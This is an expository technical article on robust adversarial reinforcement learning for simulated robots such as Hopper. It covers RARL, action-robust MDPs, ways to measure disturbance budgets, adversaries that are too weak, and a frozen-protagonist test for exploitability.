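# Disturbance strength and adversary overfitting in robust reinforcement learning

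## How a learned disturbance agent trains a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward for each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Robot controllers trained this way mostly learn in a simulator, where a robot can fall ten thousand times without damage. But no simulator exactly matches the friction, masses and motors of the real machine, and a controller that does well in simulation often fails outside it. Robust reinforcement learning methods aim to maintain performance despite this mismatch. One of them trains the controller, called the protagonist, alongside a second program, called the adversary, which is rewarded for making the protagonist fail. How hard the adversary may push strongly affects what the protagonist learns.

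### The robot as a Markov decision process

Researchers in this field often use Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has a torso, an upper leg, a lower leg and a foot, with a motor at each of the three joints. Its task is to hop forward without falling. At each step, the controller reads 11 numbers, including the joint angles and velocities, and sends three motor commands. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, includes a version in which a step lasts 8 milliseconds and an attempt, or episode, lasts at most 1,000 steps.

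The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, written as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma, s_0)$. For Hopper, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the robot can be in and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of motor commands. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which the physics engine supplies, gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is higher when the robot moves forward, the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and $s_0$ is the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

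A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Its return is the reward it collects over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps in the future counts a bit more than a third as much as an immediate one. $J$ is an expectation because both the policy and the physics may be random. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J$ while $P$ stays fixed. This undisturbed $P$ is the nominal environment, and the policy's return in it is the nominal return.

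### The robust objective

Now let the floor be more slippery than the simulated one. Formally $P$ has changed, and a high $J$ under the old $P$ is no guarantee of anything under the new one. One remedy is to train on many environments with randomly drawn masses and frictions, which researchers call domain randomization. It optimizes the average, so someone has to choose the distribution to average over, and a policy with a good average can still fail badly in some of the environments. The robust objective replaces the average with the worst case:

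$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi; P)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, which contains the transition functions the policy must be robust to. The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return.

This formula does not require a second agent. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, that dynamic programming solves it for problems small enough to write down as a table, at least when the worst case at each state-action pair is independent of the others. Hopper's states form an 11-dimensional continuum, and for problems like that the exact worst case cannot practically be computed, so a learned adversary can be used to search for it.

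The search takes the form of a zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. At every step both players see the state $s$. The protagonist chooses motor commands $a$, the adversary chooses a disturbance $f$, and the next state follows from $P(s' \mid s, a, f)$. If the protagonist receives reward $r$, the adversary receives $-r$. With $\nu$ for the adversary's policy, the objective becomes

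$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu} \; J(\pi, \nu)$$

This is the earlier formula in another form. For a fixed adversary $\nu$, averaging over the disturbances it chooses gives an ordinary transition function $P_\nu(s' \mid s, a)$. Each adversary policy therefore defines one environment, and the set of policies the adversary may use defines an uncertainty set.

With finitely many states and actions, such a game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The order of the max and the min therefore does not affect the equilibrium value, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks on continuous control tasks, where the return is typically neither concave in the protagonist's parameters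 nor convex in the adversary's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that finding the equilibrium can then be prohibitively hard, so practical methods approximate it.

### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), introduced the approximation that started the present line of work. The idea of treating nature as an opponent is older and comes from $H_\infty$ control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers against worst-case disturbances. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought it into reinforcement learning in 2005 with a method that trained an actor against a "disturber", and RARL applied it to neural network policies.

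"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (Pinto et al., 2017) treats modeling errors as extra forces on the robot. For example, if friction is higher in the world than in the simulator, the difference acts like a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. Pinto et al. argue that listing every parameter that might differ between simulator and world is not feasible, but that a policy that withstands all disturbing forces should also withstand the parameter changes. Their adversary therefore pushes on the robot at points they chose in advance based on each robot's known weak spots. On Hopper, it applies a two-dimensional force to the foot.

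Training alternates between the two agents:

1. Start both policies from random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of episodes in which both agents act, keep the states, the protagonist's actions and its rewards $r$, and update the protagonist to increase its return. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed. Run new episodes, keep the states, the adversary's actions and its rewards $-r$, and update the adversary. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
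4. Go back to step 2, until training converges or the iterations run out.

Each update is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent whose policy is held fixed is part of the environment during that update. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far a single update can move a policy, and gave both agents small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They considered the simpler option of a single fixed adversary but rejected it because the protagonist could overfit to it.

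"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compared RARL with TRPO alone on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random seeds for 500 iterations (100 for the pendulum). The scores below are the returns, without disturbances, of the best policy each method found.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | pole's center, 2 force components | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
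| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet, 6 components | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | body's center, 3 components | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot, 2 components | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | both feet, 4 components | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

In undisturbed conditions, RARL's best policies are about 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, but very slightly worse on Hopper and Swimmer. The pendulum task is too easy to distinguish the methods. RARL's advantage is clearer in the typical run than in the best one. Averaged over all 50 seeds, it scored higher on each of the four harder tasks, and its results on Hopper varied much less between runs. Better average performance is useful on a task like Walker2d, where only a small fraction of training runs produce a stable walk.

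Two further tests concern robustness proper. In the first, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies held up better than the baseline, though Pinto and colleagues give the reason themselves: these policies had trained on similar adversaries. (Whether one adversary is preparation enough became a research question of its own, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trains against several.)

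The other test trained Hopper with a torso mass of 3.53, then changed the mass, the friction coefficient, or both. The baseline's return fell sharply as friction moved away from its training value, and RARL's fell less. I find this result more informative because the protagonist had trained only against pushes, never with a changed mass or floor, and the method relies on robustness to pushes carrying over to such changes. All of the experiments were in simulation.

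The learned adversaries are fairly easy to interpret. In the pendulum task, when the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, it pushes in the direction of travel, so the pole falls unless the cart speeds up further. Against Hopper, it pushes horizontally against the motion while the foot is in the air and, once the foot lands, counteracts gravity to reduce its grip.

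RARL is now a reference point more than a leading method. Wu and colleagues still call it a dominant paradigm, but mostly to list its defects, chiefly unstable training. One cause is the alternating procedure, in which each agent's environment keeps shifting because the other agent keeps learning. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) singles out this difficulty. In the comparison by *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for continuous control, RARL had better worst-case performance than an ordinary algorithm, but plain domain randomization beat it everywhere except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Chen and colleagues compare 14 robust methods by the kind of shift they face. Among the methods that, like RARL, learn by interacting with a simulator instead of from a fixed dataset, a form of domain randomization performs best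 under shifted dynamics. Under disturbed observations and actions, the best method in that group does train against a learned adversary, but that adversary falsifies what the robot perceives instead of pushing it.

### Where a disturbance can enter

The adversary can be built in several ways, each applying the disturbance at a different point in the loop between the robot and its environment.

An external force, as in RARL, acts on the robot's body while the motors carry out the policy's commands unchanged.

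A disturbance to the action changes the command between the policy and the motors, so the robot executes $\tilde{a}$ instead of the policy's choice, $a$. Worn or badly calibrated actuators have this effect in practice. Pinto and colleagues compare a protagonist and an adversary with the same controls to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred to give their adversary powers that the protagonist lacks.

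The adversary can also set dynamics parameters such as mass, friction, gravity or the length of a limb. *Robust Gymnasium*, an earlier benchmark (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a torso whose length changes from 0.3 to 0.5. Such a change may last a whole episode, as a wrong mass would, or begin partway through.

Finally, the disturbance agent can corrupt the observation. The robot is in state $s$, but the policy acts on a false reading $\tilde{s}$. Schott and colleagues distinguish this case from the other three. Forces, altered actions and altered parameters all change the transition function, so a disturbance at even one step changes the rest of the trajectory. A false reading doesn't change the robot's true state and matters only if it makes the policy choose a different action.

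The benchmark by Gu and colleagues also includes disturbances to the reward signal, and the one by Chen and colleagues adds delays in the control loop and changes in the task's appearance or goal. A zero-sum adversary can in principle control any of these.

### The game needs a budget

The formula $\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)$ is incomplete because it doesn't specify which policies $\nu$ the adversary may choose from. An adversary that can apply unlimited force will pin Hopper to the floor, and then every protagonist policy is equally bad. The adversary's force therefore needs a limit, called the budget.

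Pinto and colleagues relate RARL to methods that optimize the average return over the worst $\alpha$ percent of cases. The adversary's maximum force plays the role of $\alpha$, with greater force corresponding to a lower percentile, but they give no formula for converting one into the other. They note that RARL with zero force is ordinary reinforcement learning, and that very high force makes the training data so lopsided that learning becomes unstable. An unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task.

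*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that in a zero-sum game, the adversary's best move is almost always the largest disturbance its budget allows. The protagonist therefore spends much of its training facing disturbances of that size.

An invented example shows how the robust choice changes with the disturbance budget. Suppose Hopper has two gaits. The fast one earns 100 undisturbed and loses 10 for every newton of push, while the careful one earns 70 and loses 2 per newton. With a budget of 1 newton, their worst-case returns are 90 and 68, so the fast gait is the robust choice. With a budget of 5 newtons, they are 50 and 60, so the careful gait is better, and the robot gives up 30 points of nominal return even if nothing ever pushes it. The robust choice switches at 3.75 newtons. At 35 newtons, the careful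 gait earns 0 and the fast one earns −250, which leaves little to learn from.

In practice, people set the limit on the adversary's strength by hand. Chen and colleagues allow their RARL adversary 5 newtons on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 10 on a task where a ball must navigate a maze. On a car-racing task, they use a limit of 5 when the agents learn with PPO, another standard training algorithm, and 2 when they learn with TRPO, even though the car and track are the same. Newtons measure only force, so limits on false sensor readings or changes in gravity need their own units.

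## What the strength of a disturbance means

Researchers can state an adversary's strength as a maximum force in newtons, a probability, a distance between two distributions, or a total over the episode. These measures don't convert into one another. Each limits one aspect of the disturbance and leaves the rest to the adversary, so two adversaries with the same stated strength can do very different amounts of damage.

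### Limits on force and sensor error at each step

A per-step cap bounds the size of the disturbance $f_t$ at every time step $t$:

$$\|f_t\| \le \varepsilon$$

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses caps of this kind on two balancing tasks. The adversary may push a pole on a cart sideways with a force of at most 2.5, and the upper link of a double pole with at most 5.

The adversary still chooses the direction, and it may push at full force on every step. A 5-newton push lasting one 8-millisecond step changes the speed of a 5-kilogram body by a negligible 8 millimeters per second. If the push continues for 125 steps, or one second, and nothing resists it, the change is 1 meter per second.

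The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of a vector's size, and the choice of norm changes the cap. The RARL adversary pushes Hopper's foot with a force that has two components. A limit of 5 newtons on each component allows a diagonal push of up to 7.1 newtons, while the same limit on the vector's length caps every push at 5 newtons. False sensor readings raise the same issue. In their survey, Schott and colleagues write the budget as $\|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the true reading, $x'$ is the false one, and $p$ specifies the norm. A robot's reading mixes angles with velocities, so a single $\epsilon$ may be a large error in one entry and a trivial one in another.

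### Action-robust MDPs

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, dispense with external forces and let the adversary interfere with the protagonist's motor commands. They define two versions of the problem, each with one parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to the percentile $\alpha$ of the previous section.)

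In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, or PR-MDP, $\alpha$ is a replacement probability. At each step the robot executes the protagonist's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$. With $\bar\pi$ for the adversary's policy, the robot behaves as if it followed

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

In the noisy action-robust MDP, or NR-MDP, $\alpha$ is a mixing weight. The robot executes a blend of the protagonist's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$ on every step:

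$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

Suppose motor commands run from −1 to 1, the protagonist commands 0.5, the adversary commands −1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Under mixing, the motor receives 0.35 every time. Under replacement, it receives 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.35 in both cases, but mixing makes the motor act slightly weak, while replacement occasionally runs it backward at full power. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden shove, and mixing to a constant interfering force, such as the effect of a heavier body.

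Mixing also limits the protagonist's commands. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an adversary pulling the other way at full strength, the strongest command that reaches the motor is 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary can cancel every command by choosing $\bar a = -a$. The formula varies between papers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* keeps the name NR-MDP but adds the adversary's action without shrinking the protagonist's, so the robot executes $a + \alpha \bar a$. In the earlier example, the motor would then receive 0.4.

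The two versions also differ in theory. For replacement, Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal, and that the order of the max and the min doesn't matter even when both players are deterministic. Mixing has neither property in general, and the best protagonist may need to act at random, because the two actions combine and an adversary that can predict the protagonist's action can pick the most damaging offset to it. Under replacement, only one action takes effect on any step, so predicting the other player's action gives no advantage.

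A designer who uses $\alpha$ doesn't have to list the masses or frictions that might be wrong, but the adversary can act only through the motors. The RARL adversary can pull Hopper's foot, but this one cannot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* gives large changes in mass and friction as examples of dynamics that an adversary limited to the motors cannot reproduce.

The same $\alpha$ can also be harder to handle on one task than on another. Tessler and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on Hopper, with five training runs per setting. They tested the policies without an adversary, on body masses that did not occur in training. Replacement worked best between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse on either side, while mixing showed no clear pattern. They then used $\alpha = 0.1$ on other simulated robots, where both versions beat the ordinary algorithm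 on most tasks. On InvertedPendulum, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, replacement did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit other tasks, and that an adversary with a large $\alpha$ may prevent the pole from balancing.

Lee and Lee's comparison supports the same conclusion, using 20 training runs per method and their own version of the pendulum task. They measure cost, so lower is better. Without disturbance, the ordinary algorithm had a cost of 0.61, compared with 4.24 for replacement and 8.17 for mixing, both at $\alpha = 0.1$.

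### A radius around the nominal dynamics

A designer can also define the uncertainty set directly, as all transition functions within some distance of the nominal one. Writing $P_0$ for the nominal transition function, the limit at each state and action is

$$D\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \delta$$

where $D$ is a divergence and $\delta$ is the radius. The meaning of $\delta$ depends on which divergence the designer picks.

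Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. If an adversary replaces the agent's action $a$ with $\bar a$ with probability $\alpha$, the next state comes from $(1-\alpha)P_0(\cdot \mid s,a) + \alpha P_0(\cdot \mid s,\bar a)$, which is at most $\alpha$ away from the nominal distribution. A replacement adversary therefore stays within a total variation radius of $\alpha$. Not every disturbance within that radius can come from replacing actions, because the radius lets the adversary move that probability to any state, while a replaced action can lead only to states that some action can reach. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), which lets the adversary take control with probability at most $\rho$, also notes that the two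 models are closely related.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence weighs each change against how likely the event was to begin with:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{s'} P(s') \ln \frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')}$$

Suppose a robot either slips or doesn't, and the adversary raises the chance of a slip to 5%. If the nominal chance is 1%, the KL divergence is 0.041. If the nominal chance is 0.1%, the divergence is 0.148, and if the nominal model never produces a slip, the divergence is infinite. A KL radius therefore limits the adversary to events that can happen under the nominal model.

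Neither measure accounts for how far the robot ends up from where it should be. A total variation radius of 0.05 allows either a 5% chance of landing a millimeter off course or a 5% chance of falling into a pit. In a deterministic simulator, even the lightest push moves all the probability to a different next state, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. Wasserstein distances avoid this problem by measuring how far the probability has to move. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a small grid world, where the distance between two next states is the ordinary distance on the map.

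Rectangularity is the independence between state-action pairs that dynamic programming relies on. It lets an adversary make Hopper's leg heavy in one state and light in the next, although a real error in the leg's mass would be the same in every state.

### Limits over a whole episode

A per-step limit renews itself at every step, so it puts no bound on the total except the one that the episode's length implies. An energy budget bounds the total directly:

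$$\sum_t \|f_t\|^2 \le E$$

Lee and Lee track this sum, with later steps discounted, but they divide the cost by it instead of capping it. Under a cap, the adversary would choose how to spread the energy. On a 1,000-step Hopper episode, $E = 1000$ allows a steady push of 1 newton, a push of 5 newtons over 40 steps, or a single push of about 32 newtons. Because the forces are squared, stronger pushes use up the energy faster, but the cap still allows them.

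Engineers in $H_\infty$ control use the same sum to grade the controller. They ask how much it amplifies the worst disturbance:

$$\|T_\pi\|_\infty^2 = \sup_{f \neq 0} \frac{\sum_t \|y_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|f_t\|^2}$$

Here $T_\pi$ is the map from disturbance to output when the controller is $\pi$, and $y_t$ is the output that should stay small, such as the pole's angle from vertical. In a linear system, doubling the disturbance quadruples both sums, so the ratio doesn't depend on the disturbance's size and the designer doesn't need to set a budget. A legged robot is nonlinear, so size matters again. It may absorb 5 newtons easily and fall over at 50.

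A designer can instead limit how many steps the adversary may act on. An adversary that may push on 10 steps out of 1,000 has to find the moments when a push does damage. Each push also needs a size limit, because a single unbounded push would be enough to make the policy fail.

One can also limit how fast the disturbance changes:

$$\|f_t - f_{t-1}\| \le L$$

With a cap of 5 newtons and $L = 0.1$, the adversary needs 100 steps to go from a full push left to a full push right. On Hopper that takes 0.8 seconds, which gives the protagonist time to react. With $L = 0$ the disturbance is constant for the whole episode, like the force of a steady wind. A rate limit alone does not limit the size of the force, because the force can rise slowly to any size if the episode is long enough.

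### Allowed, used and effective strength

All of these limits describe allowed strength, which is what the adversary is permitted to do. Used strength is what it actually does, such as the average force it applies over an episode. An adversary might use less than it is allowed because it has barely trained, because its reward includes a penalty for each unit of force, or because a harder push would do less damage.

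Effective strength is the return that the disturbance costs a particular policy:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi, \nu)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the nominal return and $J(\pi,\nu)$ the return against the adversary $\nu$. It depends on both players. The same adversary may cost one protagonist 3,000 points and another 50, so a budget alone doesn't determine it. The return during training doesn't reveal it either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* points out that a high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak, and that a low one may only mean that the protagonist is weak.

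The difference between the strength an adversary is allowed and the strength it uses affects what the protagonist learns. If the adversary always pushes at the cap $\varepsilon$, the protagonist trains against only the largest disturbances and may handle smaller ones poorly. Schott and colleagues (2026) tested how robustness carries over between strengths by corrupting HalfCheetah's sensor readings. They split each disturbance into a magnitude $\eta$ and a direction $A$, and trained some policies with $\eta$ held constant. Each of these policies did well at the magnitude it had trained on, but its robustness carried over poorly to much smaller or larger ones. Policies trained on magnitudes drawn at random up to a maximum were robust over a wider range.

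### Force and skill

The direction and timing of a disturbance can matter more than its size. In the pendulum task, the RARL adversary learned to push along the direction of travel. Pinto and colleagues point out that pushing against the motion would do less harm, because the protagonist could steady the pole by slowing the cart. To counter the learned push, the protagonist has to speed up the cart, which may then run out of track. An adversary that hasn't learned this may do less damage with 5 newtons than a skilled one does with 2.

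An unskilled adversary that pushes at random wastes most of its force, because pushes to the left mostly cancel pushes to the right. If the force at each step is drawn independently with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 newtons, the sum over 100 steps is typically about 30 newtons, compared with 300 for a steady push of 3 newtons.

Lee and Lee trained protagonists against this kind of random force on the double pole, and compared them with protagonists trained against learned adversaries capped at 5. About one random push in ten exceeded that cap. Under a constant sideways test force of 2, the policies trained on random force had an average cost of 2.54, against 0.62 for those trained with Lee and Lee's own method, which reduces the learned adversary's incentive to push hard. But random force gave lower costs than a plain RARL adversary at every test force up to 2, and RARL gave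 lower costs only at 4 and above. These figures measure the trained policies, so they don't show how much harm each kind of push did during training. They do suggest that training against a more skilled adversary doesn't automatically produce a better policy.

A designer can change the adversary's skill without changing its budget. Tessler and colleagues usually gave the protagonist several updates for each update of the adversary. When they reversed the ratio so that the adversary learned faster, performance fell, although $\alpha$ was the same and their theory for action replacement predicts no difference. They suggest that the protagonist may have had too few updates, or that the stronger adversary may have driven training toward a poor solution. A designer can also lower the adversary's skill by making its choices more random.

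### The narrow bridge

In the 2026 paper, Schott and colleagues use a narrow bridge to explain why a fixed strength is hard to choose. Some invented numbers make their example exact. A robot has to cross a bridge that takes ten steps. At each step the adversary can make it slip with probability $p$, and any slip on the bridge is a fall. Reaching the other side pays 10 and falling costs 10. A safe detour pays 4, and staying put pays 0. Without discounting, the value of crossing is

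$$10(1-p)^{10} - 10\left(1-(1-p)^{10}\right) = 20(1-p)^{10} - 10$$

| Slip probability per step | Chance of crossing safely | Value of crossing | Best choice with a detour | Best choice without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0 | cross | cross |
| 0.01 | 90% | 8.1 | cross | cross |
| 0.03 | 74% | 4.7 | cross | cross |
| 0.05 | 60% | 2.0 | detour | cross |
| 0.07 | 48% | −0.3 | detour | stay put |
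| 0.10 | 35% | −3.0 | detour | stay put |

The detour becomes better than crossing when $(1-p)^{10}$ falls below 0.7, which happens at about $p = 0.035$. If there is no detour, staying put becomes better than crossing when $(1-p)^{10}$ falls below 0.5, at about $p = 0.067$. At $p = 0.05$, a robot should therefore take the detour if there is one and cross if there isn't.

A small per-step risk compounds over many steps. If a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and any slip makes it fall, its chance of falling is about 10% over ten steps and 39% over fifty. A fifty-step bridge at 1% is about as dangerous as a ten-step bridge at 5%. In a 1,000-step episode where every step is critical, a robot with a 0.1% slip probability falls 63% of the time. A per-step limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing at how many steps a disturbance can do damage.

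The same limit also does more harm in some states than in others. Suppose the robot must cross 100 steps of open ground before the bridge, and a slip there only moves it slightly to one side. At $p = 0.05$ the robot slips about five times on the open ground and loses nothing. On the bridge, the same $p$ lowers the value of crossing from 10 to 2. A designer who sets one limit for the whole map has to choose between a trivial disturbance on open ground and a ruinous one on the bridge. Tessler and colleagues mention letting $\alpha$ vary with the state as a possible solution.

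The detour also shows a weakness of effective strength as a measure. A robot that has learned to take the detour earns 4 points with or without the adversary, so the adversary's effective strength against it is zero. This is true even though the adversary is why the robot gave up the 10 points it would have earned by crossing an undisturbed bridge.

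## When the adversary is too weak

An adversary that barely lowers the protagonist's return teaches it almost nothing, so adversarial training produces roughly the same policy as ordinary training. In their 2026 paper, Schott and colleagues note that overly weak attacks fail to produce meaningful robustness. The failure is easy to miss because the returns logged during training look excellent.

### Where the weakness comes from

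The budget may be too small. In the example of Hopper's two gaits, even a perfect adversary limited to 1 newton gives the robot no reason to learn the careful gait that it would need under a 5-newton push. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, calculate how little a small budget can do. Their attacker partly controls another agent in the protagonist's environment, such as the opponent in a simulated sumo match, and chooses that agent's action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack changes the protagonist's return by at most

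$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest possible return is 100, and this bound drops below 100 only when $\epsilon$ is under 0.005. The designer can therefore use the bound to prove an adversary harmless only when its budget is tiny, and has to measure the damage at larger budgets.

An adversary with a large budget can still be weak if it has learned poorly. Learned adversaries usually explore by adding random noise to their actions, and *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) attributes their slow learning to this. Learning is also harder when the adversary has more outputs to choose. An adversary that falsifies sensor readings directly must choose one number per reading, which means 11 on Hopper and 111 on Ant, a four-legged robot. PA-AD, the attack in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), makes the learning problem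 smaller. A learned "director" picks the direction in which to push the protagonist's action, and an "actor" then computes a false reading, within the budget, that pushes it that way. On Hopper the director chooses 3 numbers per step instead of 11.

An adversary's network cannot express some disturbances, however long it trains. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* gives the example of a robot walking east in a wind that may come from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always blows the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to lean against it. The usual alternative samples the force from a normal distribution, and if the distribution is wide, the gusts cancel out on average. Neither adversary can blow steadily from the north in one episode and steadily from the south in the next, although both winds are within the allowed strength.

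A programming error can also weaken an adversary. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found one in the published code of a defense that searches, at each state, for the false reading that changes the policy's action most. The search starts at the true reading, where the gradient is zero, so it cannot move without added noise. The error left almost no noise early in training. Later methods that built on this code inherited the error.

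Finally, the protagonist may learn faster than the adversary. The adversary adapts to the protagonist as it was at the last update, so if the protagonist has changed a lot since then, the disturbance targets an outdated policy. Giving both agents the same number of updates doesn't guarantee that they learn at the same speed, because their learning rates can differ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, gave each agent one update in turn and did not tune that ratio. But in their runs with simple feedforward networks, the adversary's policy learning rate was about three times the protagonist's on Hopper and a fifth of it on Ant.

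### Why the training return hides it

The return that a protagonist $\pi$ earns against its training adversary $\nu_{\text{train}}$ is the sum of two unknown numbers:

$$J(\pi, \nu_{\text{train}}) = \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu) + \text{slack}$$

The return logged during training is the worst-case return plus a slack, which is the damage that the training adversary fails to do. The slack is zero only if no adversary within the disturbance budget could do more damage. The log records only the sum, so a rising curve doesn't show whether the worst-case return or the slack has grown.

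Four invented cases show the possible combinations:

| Protagonist | Training adversary | Nominal return | Training return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust | strong | 3,200 | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| fragile | feeble | 3,200 | 3,000 | 400 |
| fragile | strong | 3,200 | 500 | 400 |
| unskilled | feeble | 600 | 500 | 400 |

The nominal return, which is easy to measure, separates the two cases with a training return of 500. A protagonist that earns 3,200 undisturbed has learned the task and is losing to its adversary, while one that earns 600 has not learned it. But the two cases with a training return of 3,000 cannot be told apart without a stronger adversary.

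The same ambiguity makes the training return a bad basis for choosing settings. If a designer tries ten learning rates for the adversary and keeps the run with the highest return, that may be the run whose adversary learned least. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* instead selects settings by performance on environments with altered mass and friction.

### The frozen-protagonist test

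As in RARL's alternating updates, a player whose opponent is fixed faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to measure how badly an opponent can beat a game-playing program. Zhang and colleagues apply it to false sensor readings. The protagonist's frozen policy and the physics together form a new Markov decision process, in which the adversary's action is the false reading and its reward is $-r$. The optimal policy of that process is the strongest possible adversary. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it without access to the protagonist's weights.

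The test then runs as follows:

1. Freeze the protagonist's weights, and any running averages that its code uses to rescale sensor readings.
2. Measure its return without an adversary and against the training adversary.
3. Start a new adversary from random weights, give it the same budget, and train it on $-r$ until the protagonist's return stops falling.
4. Repeat step 3 with other random seeds, learning rates and exploration settings, and if possible with other types of adversary.
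5. Run the most damaging adversary on new episodes. The lowest of many noisy averages is partly luck, and new episodes remove that part.
6. Subtract the return against this fresh adversary from the return against the training adversary:

$$G = J(\pi, \nu_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, \nu_{\text{fresh}})$$

A large gap $G$ means the training adversary missed weaknesses in the final protagonist. The adversary may have been weak in general, or the protagonist may have learned tricks that work only against that opponent. Swapping adversaries between training runs helps separate these explanations. A negative gap means the fresh adversary is weaker than the old one and needs more training.

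The gap can be near zero because the budget is too small. If both adversaries can push with at most 1 newton, both may be harmless, which makes the gap zero. To detect this, the designer has to repeat the test with larger budgets, up to the strongest disturbance that might occur in deployment.

Running the test on saved copies of the policy shows when robustness appears. Zhang and colleagues attacked one of their Hopper agents at five points in training with Robust Sarsa, an attack that first trains a separate network to estimate the value of the protagonist's actions. After 20% of training, the nominal return was 3,440, slightly above its final value of 3,291, but the return under attack was 716, compared with 2,244 at the end. The agent gained most of its robustness after that point, which nominal return alone would not have shown.

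A second measure is how much training the fresh adversary needs. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but the losing line is much harder to find. In *Adversarial policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against agents that had learned by playing themselves. According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), those adversaries needed only 3% of the steps used to train the agents.

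### An upper bound on the worst case

The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst case that the test finds:

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu) \le J(\pi, \nu_{\text{fresh}})$$

A successful attack therefore proves that a policy is weak, while a failed attack proves little. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a two-player game, a fresh opponent trained to convergence beat every frozen policy more than half the time. It won 94% of games against a policy trained with League, a method designed for two-player games. These results show that none of the policies could have been close to a Nash equilibrium.

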